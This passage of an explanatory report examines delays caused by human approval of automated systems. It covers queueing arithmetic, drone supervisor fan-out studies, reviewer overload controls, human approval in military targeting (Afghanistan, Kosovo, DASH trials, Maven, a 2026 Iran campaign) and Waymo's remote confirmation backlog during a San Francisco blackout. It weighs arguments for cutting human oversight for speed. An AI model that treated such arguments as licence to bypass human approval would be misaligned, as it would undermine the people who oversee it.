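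Even a very large pool of remote operators can be overwhelmed when many vehicles need help at once for the same reason. In *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, Goodall (2024) considers a future in which all American driving is automated. He estimates that if a car needs help once every 397 hours and each call lasts five minutes, 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support the whole country. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston alone at any moment. If a blocked signal or a false road closure stopped all of them at once, they would outnumber the country's remote operators by nearly eight to one, and many of those operators would be off duty.

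Ordinary daily variation in demand can also cause long waits. Madadi, Nadi and colleagues (2023), in *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations*, simulated trucks in the Dutch province of South Holland whose drivers sit in a remote centre and switch between trucks. With three operators for every ten trucks and a nine-hour shift, trucks that had to queue waited 84.7 minutes on average, even though the operators were busy only 72 per cent of the time. The 72 per cent figure is an average over the whole simulation, which ran until the last truck had finished, so it includes quieter periods as well as the hours when many trucks wanted to leave.

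The wait almost disappeared with six operators for every ten trucks. With three for every ten and the work spread over 24 hours, Madadi and colleagues found average waits of 4 to 12 minutes. These operators drive the trucks for whole trips, which is far more work than approving a decision, but timing matters for reviewers too. Even when reviewers' average utilisation is low, requests can still wait a long time if most of them arrive at the same time of day.

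### The limit on total speed-up

Review also limits how much time automation can save. Suppose a task takes a person 20 minutes and a machine 10 seconds, but a reviewer needs four minutes to check the machine's result. The task now takes 250 seconds instead of 1,200, so it is 4.8 times faster, when without review it would be 120 times faster. Even if the machine worked instantly, the task would be only five times faster. Computer scientists call this kind of limit Amdahl's law.

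This calculation assumes that the reviewer is free when the machine finishes. At four minutes a check, she can handle 15 tasks an hour. If 12 arrive each hour, the formula for a single reviewer gives a mean delay of 20 minutes. Each task then takes slightly longer than it took by hand, assuming that a person used to start on it at once. Oversight therefore removes the gain in speed on each task, but output is still four times higher, because the reviewer approves 12 tasks an hour and someone working by hand finishes only three.

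*Queue & AI* (2026) analyses this split between working time and waiting time. In its model, tasks arrive at random for a human team, which handles each one by hand or by checking an AI's draft. AI can reduce the average human time per task and still increase the average wait across the workflow.

Uneven review times can lengthen delays even when the average review gets faster. Suppose a better display lets the bank's clerk settle nine freezes out of ten in 5 seconds, but the tenth now takes 205 seconds. Her average review time falls from 30 seconds to 25. At 96 cases an hour, the mean delay rises from 150 seconds to 194, because each long case holds up all the cases behind it. If the bank sent the difficult cases to a different person, the clerk's queue would almost vanish.

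Mistakes that reviewers miss also take human time to fix. According to *Queue & AI*, using AI makes sense only if review and expected repairs together take less human time than doing the task by hand. In the 20-minute example, suppose one approved result in ten contains an error that takes 20 minutes to fix. The average human time per task then rises from four minutes to six, and the largest possible gain in output falls from five times to about 3.3 times.

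### How many machines one person can supervise

Engineers who work with drones and robots usually start from the supervisor and ask how many machines one person can look after. They call that number fan-out, and *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on controlling drone fleets through a mixed-reality display, shows that researchers still use it. The basic formula is

fan-out = *NT*/*IT* + 1.

Neglect time (*NT*) is how long a machine can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (*IT*) is how long the operator needs to bring it back up. If a drone can fly for ten minutes alone and then needs two minutes of attention, the operator can attend to five others while it flies, so the fan-out (the number of drones one operator can handle) is 10/2 + 1, or six.

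Both times have to be considered together. *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) points out that a shorter interaction is not always more efficient. If the operator gives the drone one minute instead of two, but it needs help again after five minutes instead of ten, the fan-out is still six.

Six is also too optimistic, because six drones that each need two minutes in every twelve would keep the operator busy all the time. At full utilisation, the queueing formula predicts long waits when requests arrive irregularly. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. On that basis, the operator in the example should have about four drones.

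Cummings and Mitchell correct the formula by adding waiting time (*WT*):

fan-out = *NT*/(*IT* + *WT*) + 1.

Waiting time includes time in the queue and time when a drone has a problem the operator hasn't noticed. Time the operator spends thinking about a problem is already part of the interaction time. If each drone waits two minutes on average before it gets attention, the fan-out is 10/(2 + 2) + 1, or 3.5, so one operator can handle three drones instead of six.

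The correction is hard to use for planning because waiting time rises as the operator takes on more machines. An average measured with four drones may be much too low for ten. Cummings and Mitchell describe their result as an upper limit, not a forecast of how many vehicles a person could control.

### The experiment with four drones

To find out how long the waits were, the two researchers asked 12 people to supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy enemy air defences. The participants were students, reserve officer trainees and serving military personnel. Nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated drones professionally. After at least 90 minutes of training, each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13.

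The drones followed planned routes, and the operator changed the plan when threats or targets changed. Three people worked at each of four levels of automation. At the lowest level, the computer showed the schedule as a table of text. At the second, it showed a visual timeline. At the third, it also highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once and recommended changes. At the highest level, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself, after giving the operator 30 seconds to veto each action.

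The researchers recorded three kinds of waiting.

| Kind of wait | What the researchers timed | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | From the operator selecting a drone with a problem to sending it a solution | 81.5 seconds | 57.6 seconds |
| Queue | A drone waiting while the operator dealt with another | 35.0 seconds | 43.4 seconds |
| Unnoticed problem | A drone needing attention while the operator did nothing about it | 263.7 seconds | 239.7 seconds |

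Unnoticed problems accounted for more than two-thirds of the combined average wait. A participant might forget to fire at a target and leave the drone circling, or fail to see that another drone was flying into a danger area. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the busier session into their formula, the predicted number of drones one operator could control fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the level of automation. The 36 per cent fall was at the highest level, so operators overlooked problems even when the computer did the arming and firing.

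The version with recommendations worked badly. In their longer report on the experiment, *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) explain that participants tried to perfect the whole schedule instead of fixing the next few minutes, and became overwhelmed. The version with the veto window acted faster and did best on several measures, but its drones also destroyed more friendly targets by mistake, an error that a veto is supposed to prevent.

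If the finding about unnoticed problems holds up, designers should try to help operators notice problems sooner. Hiring more reviewers or giving them simpler forms would do little for a drone whose operator doesn't know it needs help, but a clear alarm might do more. Prior approval has an advantage here because the machine flags each decision that needs attention, whereas live monitoring may rely on the operator to spot the problem.

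The figures themselves deserve little weight. With three people at each level, one unusually slow participant could change the result for a whole version of the software, and Cummings and Mitchell warn that the small sample limits how far the findings apply. The standard deviations are almost as large as the means, or larger. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time, so 263.7 seconds is not an estimate of the delay on an actual mission. The operators were also planning routes and, at the lower levels, firing weapons, so the experiment measured much more than the effect of an approval rule.

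*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) describes an experiment in which people watch seven-second clips of simulated drone swarms. One drone disappears partway through, and the viewer has to report its colour. The researchers vary the size of the swarm and record accuracy and perceived workload. The experiment tests how well people keep track of many machines, which is relevant to unnoticed problems. It does not measure how long a machine waits for help, so it can neither confirm nor correct the reductions of 36 to 67 per cent.

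### What an overloaded system should do

A company can decide in advance what will happen when its reviewers fall behind. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) propose reviewer capacity thresholds. The company would set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer over a period, with separate limits for different levels of risk. It would also track the age of the queue, the number of approvals per hour, the time spent on each case and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. If the load went over the limit, the system would have to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

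These measures are more effective than they may sound because the queueing curve is steep. Suppose the company sets the limit at 70 per cent of the reviewer's time, which is 84 cases an hour for someone who can handle 120. When 114 arrive each hour, the mean delay is ten minutes. Pausing the agents that send the 30 least important requests cuts the delay for the rest to 100 seconds. Slowing every agent by about a quarter has the same effect on the queue, but it also holds up urgent work. A second reviewer who shares the queue cuts the delay to about 39 seconds without stopping any agent, if the company can find a trained person while the overload lasts.

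*SARC* lists similar options for a queue at full utilisation, including two harsher ones. The company can forbid a whole class of actions or treat every unanswered request as a refusal. Both prevent unchecked actions, which is reasonable for a request to delete a database but not for one to freeze a stolen card.

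## Human approval in military targeting

In most air strikes, the crew cannot attack until someone with authority approves, and the target may be gone by then. Air defences are the main exception, because incoming missiles leave no time to approve each shot. But people also need time to find a target, identify it and choose a weapon, and accounts of slow strikes often include all of that time in the delay caused by human control.

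### Where approval comes in the sequence

American forces divide an attack on a newly discovered target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Officers call the sequence the kill chain. In the fourth step, staff choose a weapon and ask for permission to use it.

| Step | What happens | Where people add time |
|---|---|---|
| Find | A drone, satellite or soldier detects something that may be a target | Analysts search video and images |
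| Fix | Staff establish exactly where it is and what it is | Identification, such as telling friendly vehicles from hostile ones |
| Track | A sensor keeps it in view | Little in itself, but someone must keep watching until the attack |
| Target | Staff match a weapon to the target and seek permission | Estimates of civilian harm, legal advice, command approval |
| Engage | The crew attacks | Last checks, or a late withdrawal of approval |
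| Assess | Analysts examine the damage | None for this attack, though a second one may have to wait |

Identifying a target would take time even without command approval, because an autonomous weapon would still have to tell a troop carrier from a bus. Some of the other tasks can overlap. If a lawyer takes six minutes to check a target while other staff take ten to choose a weapon and a route, the legal check adds no time. Command approval is harder to overlap with other tasks because the commander usually wants to see their results first.

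Forces can also do much of this work early. They can identify a bridge or headquarters, get legal advice and approve the strike long before the day of the attack, so an approval that takes three weeks need not delay the attack. Delays are harder to avoid when targets move or appear without warning.

### Strikes that waited for permission

Early in the Afghan war of 2001, American forces were watching a compound that they thought housed Mullah Omar, the Taliban leader. *Reach-Forward* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2002) recounts press reports that by the time someone approved a strike, the vehicles around the compound had dispersed and Omar was gone. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the war from Tampa, Florida, or his senior staff often approved or refused individual strikes. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, had to personally approve any strike on a newly spotted target, such as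 a vehicle thought to carry senior Taliban or al-Qaeda leaders. The air commander was in Saudi Arabia, eight time zones from Tampa, according to Armed Forces Journal.

Omar's escape comes closest to showing that approval caused the delay, because the attackers had apparently found their target and lacked only permission. It is still a weak measurement, because the magazine doesn't give the length of the wait and nobody knows whether Omar was in the compound when the attackers requested permission.

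In a second well-known case from that war, Franks conceded that his forces may have watched a convoy near Kandahar for three and a half hours before striking it. He explained that they first had to establish whether vehicles on those roads belonged to friends or enemies, and that aid convoys used the same routes. Some of that time was therefore spent on identification, but the public record doesn't show how much.

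When officers near the target held the authority, strikes could be quick. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Sensor to Shooter* (2002) describes how a forward air controller, who directs aircraft from near the front line, spotted Taliban troops and tanks on a ridge. He sent their position to the command centre, which passed it to a B-52 bomber, and the bombs hit 19 minutes later. In that area the controller could approve strikes on certain kinds of target, including tanks, so nobody had to call Tampa for permission. But unlike Omar, the tanks were in plain view and easy to identify, so delegation explains only part of the difference.

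In the Kosovo war of 1999, the need for approval limited the whole bombing campaign. More than a dozen NATO governments had a say over what to bomb, and approving a fixed target took 14 days on average. NATO started with only 51 approved targets, and its commander, General Wesley Clark, had to rush more through the approval process when he wanted to expand the bombing. When targets are approved more slowly than aircraft can strike them, approval limits the pace of a campaign, even if a two-week delay hardly matters for any one building, which will still be there. Some governments also withdrew approval after take-off, and aircraft already on their way turned back.

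Pilots hunting Serbian vehicles in Kosovo often had to ask the command centre for permission to strike, and they complained of missed chances. But in at least one case the check rightly stopped a strike, because drone video showed a civilian farm tractor near an armoured carrier. A count of missed chances would include that case unless someone reviewed the video.

In the Gulf War of 1991, the American commander reviewed plans but left individual strikes to his air commanders. He and the defence secretary settled some of the hardest questions before the bombing began. In December 1990, for example, they debated whether to attack bunkers thought to hold biological weapons, since the strikes might release toxins. During the campaign, aircraft often hit more than 1,000 aim points a day, far more than in Afghanistan. An article in Air & Space Forces Magazine concludes that keeping too much authority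 at the top would eventually stall a large campaign. The magazine belongs to an association that supports the Air Force, and the article takes the airmen's side, but the contrast between the wars supports its conclusion. People were in charge of strikes in all of these wars, and the long waits came when the person who could approve a strike was far away, very senior or one of many approvers.

### The Air Force's planning trials

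If software speeds up everything before approval, the wait for approval becomes a larger share of the total time. The US Air Force measured part of that speed-up in 2025 in a series of trials in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The trials timed planning but not approval, and the Air Force was evaluating its own programme.

In July, six companies and one military team had two weeks to build software for DASH-2 that matches weapons to targets. Human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Major General Robert Claude in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The software was therefore about 400 times faster per plan, but some of its plans would not have worked. The mistakes were subtle, such as not choosing the right sensor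 for the weather, and Claude expected that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

The official account, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), is more positive and describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". In one case only 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, although one adjustment would have raised the figure above 90. The two accounts are compatible if the human plans also contained many mistakes.

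According to the same account, two of the companies each had software that produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need five hours for a single problem. In practice she would look at only the first few, so the software would also have to rank its solutions well.

The most quoted figures come from the September trial, DASH-3. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people typically took around 19 minutes to draw up plans, and that evaluators judged 48 per cent of those plans viable and tactically valid. Software could produce plans in under a minute, and the best software reached 97 per cent on the same measure. Henley works in the public affairs office of the Air Force wing whose squadron hosted the trial.

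Colonel John Ohlund, who led the programme, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that several features of DASH-3 favoured the machines. The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and put the staff under pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background documents, which people forgot or misremembered under stress. The company with the best software had cleaned and reformatted all the data beforehand. The comparison is also between the best of several tools, at 97 per cent, and the average for people, at 48 per cent.

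Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that producing possible plans is one of 13 steps towards an order that units can carry out. The steps surely differ in length, but if they all took equally long, cutting this one from 19 minutes to one minute would shorten the whole process by about 7 per cent.

If a commander needed ten minutes to approve each plan, the software would cut the total time from 29 minutes to 11. Approval would take up about 90 per cent of that time, up from about a third, but the strike would still happen 18 minutes sooner.

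### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The Maven Smart System is the American software most often cited in claims about faster targeting. Palantir, a data company, builds it for the Pentagon. It combines drone video, satellite images and other intelligence on one map, marks possible targets, suggests aircraft or weapons to strike them, and lets staff forward the strike request.

Maven's best-known result comes from exercises by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Probasco interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one development exercise. That makes hers the fullest public account, but the comparison depends largely on people who built or used the system. She doesn't define "performance",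 and the soldiers were firing at practice targets.

Maven keeps the approval step. According to Probasco, the software sends a request to the chain of command, which then approves the strike. Before Maven, staff handled the request, the permission and every other step manually. Some of the gain may therefore come from delivering the commander's answer faster, without leaving the commander less time to think.

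Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, says that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. His remark appears in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. The figures are rough, but if they are right, software that eliminated the gathering could make the work more than 30 times faster without reducing the time for human judgment.

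Other claims about Maven also mostly concern how fast information moves. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* says that delivering targeting information once took 12 hours and now takes under a minute. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with cutting the time to get threat warnings into a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds in the war with Iran. Nobody has to approve a warning, so this improvement has little to do with oversight.

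Probasco describes Army leaders' hope that firing units will make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work equally and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds. If one commander had to approve all of them, each would get 3.6 seconds. Many dismissals would be quick, and nobody has reported a unit sustaining that rate in combat. But at the full rate, a single approver could do little more than press a button. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that such a button does not by itself demonstrate control, Military Times reported.

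### The pace of the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and a missile hit a girls' school in the city of Minab. CSIS says the total was ten times what was possible before Maven, but it doesn't explain the baseline. The comparison is weak because the 1991 campaign hit more than 1,000 aim points on many days without such software, although one target can contain several aim points.

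Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, found in *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) that the United States and Israel together hit more targets a day in the opening phase in Iran than in any other campaign of recent decades. It warns that militaries variously publish targets, strikes or munitions, which can't be converted into one another. Israel's attacks on Gaza in October 2023 averaged about 478 targets a day, while the American campaign in Yemen in 2025 averaged fewer than 20. Israel claimed 1,600 targets in one day in Lebanon in September 2024, but later that week the number fell to 280 a day.

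Central Command (the American headquarters for the Middle East) and the White House published running totals during the war. The totals appear in CSIS's *$3.7 Billion*, Mobility Engineering Technology's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury*, Air & Space Forces Magazine and the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The last column below shows the approximate daily rate since the previous total.

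| Period | Targets struck by American forces | Rate since the previous total |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | 1,000 a day |
| First 100 hours | Nearly 2,000 | 320 a day |
| First 10 days | More than 5,000 | 510 a day |
| To 23 March (day 24) | More than 10,000 | 360 a day |
| First 38 days | More than 13,000 | 210 a day |

The daily rates are rough because the totals are rounded, but no later period came close to the first day's rate. Even the first day averaged about 42 targets an hour, a small fraction of the 1,000 decisions the Army hopes for.

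The opening figure is also a poor measure of how fast anyone approved targets during the war. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Israel gathered intelligence for years before the attack, including by monitoring hacked traffic cameras in Tehran. Planners had presumably identified and cleared many of the first day's targets in advance. After three weeks the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. Small Wars Journal attributes that pace to aircraft maintenance, crew rest and the time needed to develop new targets. Of these, only target development includes any approval, along with much other work.

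Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said that AI had helped cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. He did not say how long a lawyer or commander now spends on a strike, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor (2026) on how Maven had performed. There is good evidence that the campaign was fast and fair evidence that software helped, but no public measurement of the delay that approval caused.

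### The case for speed

Pete Hegseth issued the memorandum *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026) seven weeks before the attack. It aims to make the armed forces "AI-first". GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes its central claim, that military AI will be a race and "therefore speed wins". A Barrier Removal Board is to meet monthly and may waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI.

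The passage about speed mainly concerns deployment delay, the time the armed forces take to learn and adopt new software. A board that waives paperwork for a new program doesn't let the program fire without permission. But it might be able to waive the senior reviews under Directive 3000.09, which are department policy. The board would lose any such power if Congress wrote those reviews into law, as the Senate committee proposes.

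The Cipher Brief extends its point about human speed, arguing that keeping full human control guarantees defeat against an enemy whose machines act without approval. Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, which sells software meant to shorten the kill chain, has similarly claimed that cutting it from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete.

The Cipher Brief's best evidence comes from computer security. It cites an industry tracker showing that the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack exploiting it fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. A repair that waits two days for a reviewer would now often arrive after the attack. The piece has no comparable figures for physical combat and no example of a force that lost a battle because it waited for approval. It treats lethal decisions as the harder case and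 doesn't recommend rushing to full autonomy for them.

### When a faster answer changes the result

Human approval loses a target only if the target stays within reach long enough for the machine to do its share of the work, but not long enough for a person to approve the strike as well. Suppose that after a missile launcher is discovered, the software needs one minute and a commander needs another ten to approve the strike. If the launcher drives off after 30 seconds, it escapes with or without the approval step, and if it stays for 20 minutes, the strike hits it either way. Approval makes a difference only if the launcher leaves between one and 11 minutes after discovery.

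Faster software changes which launchers escape because of approval. When finding a launcher and planning the strike took 30 minutes, a ten-minute approval made a difference only for launchers that left between 30 and 40 minutes, since those that left sooner would have escaped anyway. Once the software needs only one minute, approval makes the difference for launchers that leave between one and 11 minutes. If crews usually fire and drive off within ten minutes, far more escapes are now due to the same approval rule, even though the force hits more targets overall.

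Iran's missile launches fell by about 90 per cent in the first 100 hours of the operation, a drop that Heinrichs's *How the First 100 Hours of Operation Epic Fury Shaped the Ceasefire* credits to the American and Israeli attack. This gives some support to the idea that speed matters, because hitting launchers early helps if it stops them from firing again. But the drop doesn't show how much was due to quick decisions during the war, strikes planned beforehand or Iran saving its missiles. American forces also achieved their part of the drop with whatever approval steps they had in place.

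Many other targets allowed more time for review. The White House count includes 1,450 targets in Iran's industrial base, and factories don't move. An extra hour of review for such targets doesn't slow the campaign, provided that reviewers approve targets at least as fast as aircraft can attack them.

Meeting that condition does not have to take many people. If each target needs half an hour of a lawyer's time, 400 targets a day would take 200 hours, or 17 lawyers on 12-hour shifts. Air & Space Forces Magazine estimates that the United States had close to 300 fighter aircraft deployed for the campaign, and adding a lawyer would cost far less than adding an aircraft. But if one person had to approve all 400 targets, that person would have only 3.6 minutes for each, even without sleeping. Delegating approval to more officers would remove this limit while still requiring a human decision on every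 strike.

The supply of munitions was a harder limit on strikes. CSIS's *The 850 Tomahawks Launched in Operation Epic Fury* reports that American ships and submarines fired more than 850 Tomahawk cruise missiles in the first four weeks, at $3.6 million each. CSIS expects replacing them to take time. RUSI, a British defence institute, judged that stocks of some long-range strike weapons and interceptors were nearing exhaustion. Faster approval would only have used up those stocks sooner. Cheaper short-range bombs eased the shortage once Iran's air defences were weaker, but aircraft have to carry them closer to their targets, and crews need rest.

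A force can also run out of targets worth hitting. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was "mostly exhausted" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Airwars cites reporting by the Israeli magazine +972 that Israel's air force used to run out of militarily valuable targets in Gaza at 100 to 200 a day, until an AI system supplied more. The added targets may not have been as valuable as the earlier ones, and a longer list also gives the approvers more to check.

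Targeting software could not control political decisions. The United States announced a two-week ceasefire on 7 April, after less than six weeks of bombing. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers were getting through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of the strikes with military victory.

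## Remote confirmation for driverless cars

There is no public measurement of how long air strikes wait for approval, but there is a partial record of how long driverless taxis wait for human confirmation. Most of that record concerns Waymo, and the most detailed part covers the San Francisco power cut of December 2025.

### How a car asks for help

When a Waymo car's software is uncertain how to proceed, for example at a junction where the traffic lights are out, it sends a question to a remote worker. The worker answers, and the software then decides whether to follow the advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) stresses that these workers only respond to the cars' questions and neither drive the cars nor watch them continuously.

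At a dark junction this works much like prior approval, because the car stays where it is until someone answers. But the bank's clerk sees every card freeze that the program proposes, while a Waymo worker sees only the cases that the software flags as uncertain. Cases in which the software is confident but wrong never reach the worker. In November 2026 California banned Waymo from its freeways after several incidents, including one in which a car rolled into a construction site without braking, according to the journalist Andrew Hawkins in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026). The software apparently detected no problem there, so even an instant answer from a remote worker would not have helped.

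In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half are in the Philippines and the rest are in Arizona and Michigan, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. The 70 include an American team that deals with collisions and emergency services, so not all of them are free to answer routine questions.

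### Network delay is the small part

A message between a car and a remote worker typically takes 150 milliseconds if the worker is in the United States and 250 if the worker is abroad, so a question and its answer spend 0.3 or 0.5 seconds on the network. Five seconds for the worker to look at the scene and reply would be ten times the slower network delay. A two-minute standstill, the threshold at which California counts a stop, is 240 times the slower network delay. Moving all the work to the United States would save 0.2 seconds per question, while a shortage of free workers can delay a car by minutes.

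Network delay has nevertheless attracted political attention. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies that run driverless vehicles, and *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from his office, sets out their answers. The reported average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. May Mobility gave a worst case of 500 milliseconds and Zoox one of 333, while Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The senator's staff regard this spread as a serious risk and cite research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

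That research is about people steering a vehicle from a distance, which Waymo's workers don't do. It applies better to Tesla, whose remote workers can drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour. No research or federal standard has established how much delay is dangerous for remote advice, as the senator's report acknowledges.

Hawkins told KJZZ that delay becomes a big issue on a freeway at 70 miles an hour, where a car may have only a fraction of a second to respond. At that speed, the car travels about 16 metres during half a second of network delay and about 156 metres while a worker thinks for five seconds. A connection with no delay would remove only the 16 metres. The car therefore has to handle sudden danger by itself and request remote confirmation only where it can safely wait.

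### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the cars sometimes request a remote worker's confirmation before crossing.

Some traffic lights were out by noon, according to Waymo's filing with the state regulator, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 3 PM the company began to recall some cars because its own facilities had lost power. Confirmation requests rose far above normal at about 5 PM. Answers took longer, and some cars waited for them at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 PM and hurried to park the cars or bring them back. It announced the suspension a little after 7 PM, Mission Local (2025) reported, and resumed most of the service the next day.

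Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent at least some time driving in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, nearly two per car. In over 96 per cent of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. The stops total at least 53 hours, and possibly much more, because two minutes is the minimum for each.

Requests for confirmation did not cause all of those stops. Waymo says its count may also include cars that were stuck in congestion, behind a stationary vehicle, or stopped because of other people's erratic driving. The company has an interest in blaming traffic, but the explanation is plausible, and some of that traffic was Waymo's own cars. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points to images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so one car waiting for an answer may have produced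 several stops in the count.

The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Even if every long stop had happened at a different dark signal, fewer than a quarter of the crossings would have involved a two-minute wait. This share makes the evening look better than it was, because the total includes the easy hours before 5 PM.

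In March 2026, San Francisco's supervisors held a hearing on the blackout. A summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describes "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at darkened intersections or in traffic lanes". That would be nearly twice as many cars as Waymo had in the area. The figure evidently comes from the 1,593 stops, but many of those involved the same cars, and not all happened at dark junctions. Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site, made the same mistake when it wrote that the blackout left over 1,500 of the cars inoperable.

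The city's evidence about emergency vehicles is more damaging to Waymo than the inflated total. At least three Waymo cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. SFCTA also counts at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve by hand, which matches the remaining 4 per cent of stops in Waymo's filing. In that filing, Waymo declined to speculate about the effect on emergency crews and mentioned only two cars that the crews had moved themselves. It isn't publicly known whether the three cars were waiting for an answer from a remote worker.

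Emergency staff had to wait for Waymo too. Dispatchers rang the company 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the line, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the American magazine Fast Company. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its hotline for emergency crews. Mayor Daniel Lurie could not get through at first either. AI Incident Database quotes him as saying he then asked Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road immediately. In its filing, Waymo attributes the suspension to street conditions and doesn't mention his request.

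### Where the car waits

Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith had suggested several possible causes. The mobile network might have failed, the cars might have rejected everything the workers recommended, or the company might have sorted requests badly once they exceeded its capacity. Waymo's later account of a backlog points to overload, but poor sorting could have made the backlog worse. If five cars are stuck in a line, a system that treats each car separately may answer the last one first, which achieves nothing because that car can't move until the others do.

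Smith also argues that engineers should classify a car partly by what it does while it waits. On the industry's usual scale, a level 4 car can bring itself to safety without human help, while a level 3 car may need a person to take over. If a car keeps moving safely or reaches a safe stop while it waits, Smith would call it level 4. If it halts in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, he thinks level 3 is arguably the better label.

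The same two-minute wait does far more harm in a junction than at the kerb, where it delays only the passenger. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars are often designed to pull over when they can't communicate with a remote worker in time. Fortune (2025) reported that during the blackout, some of Waymo's cars stopped in the middle of junctions and other drivers had to swerve around them. Training cars to wait out of the way wouldn't make the decision any faster, but it would prevent much of the harm. This is difficult in a traffic jam, however, because the car may have no clear path to the kerb.

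### Asking fewer questions

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was young, and that they worked in smaller outages. After the blackout, it began to adapt them to a larger fleet. By the end of January 2026, it had an alert for sudden rises in confirmation requests about dark traffic signals, so that staff could react sooner. It could also mark a whole area as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of requests they send. The company told the March hearing that it had also given its hotline staff more training and created a way to prioritize urgent problems.

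Marking the area is the most promising of these changes because it prevents many of the requests. When a whole neighbourhood loses power, marking it once can replace many separate answers about its junctions.

The drawback is that workers check fewer crossings when the streets are most chaotic. How much that matters depends on how often they used to refuse. If they approved nearly every crossing, the checks mostly added delay, and little is lost by dropping them. If they refused one in 20, cars in a marked area may now attempt some of those crossings unless the extra context stops them. Waymo has not published the refusal rate.

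No later power cut on the same scale appears to have tested the change. Waymo's cars got stuck in San Francisco again in 2026, but in situations where information about a power cut would not have helped. On 4 July they were caught in holiday gridlock (Clark, 2026, *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*), and Lurie contacted the state about their part in the congestion (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*). On 18 November cars blocked junctions on flooded streets, and the company paused its service at about 11 AM (Engadget, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco*).

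Waymo agreed to pause service ahead of the next storm, on 23 November (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). Such a pause keeps stalled cars off the streets and prevents a queue of confirmation requests, but it also leaves passengers without service.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

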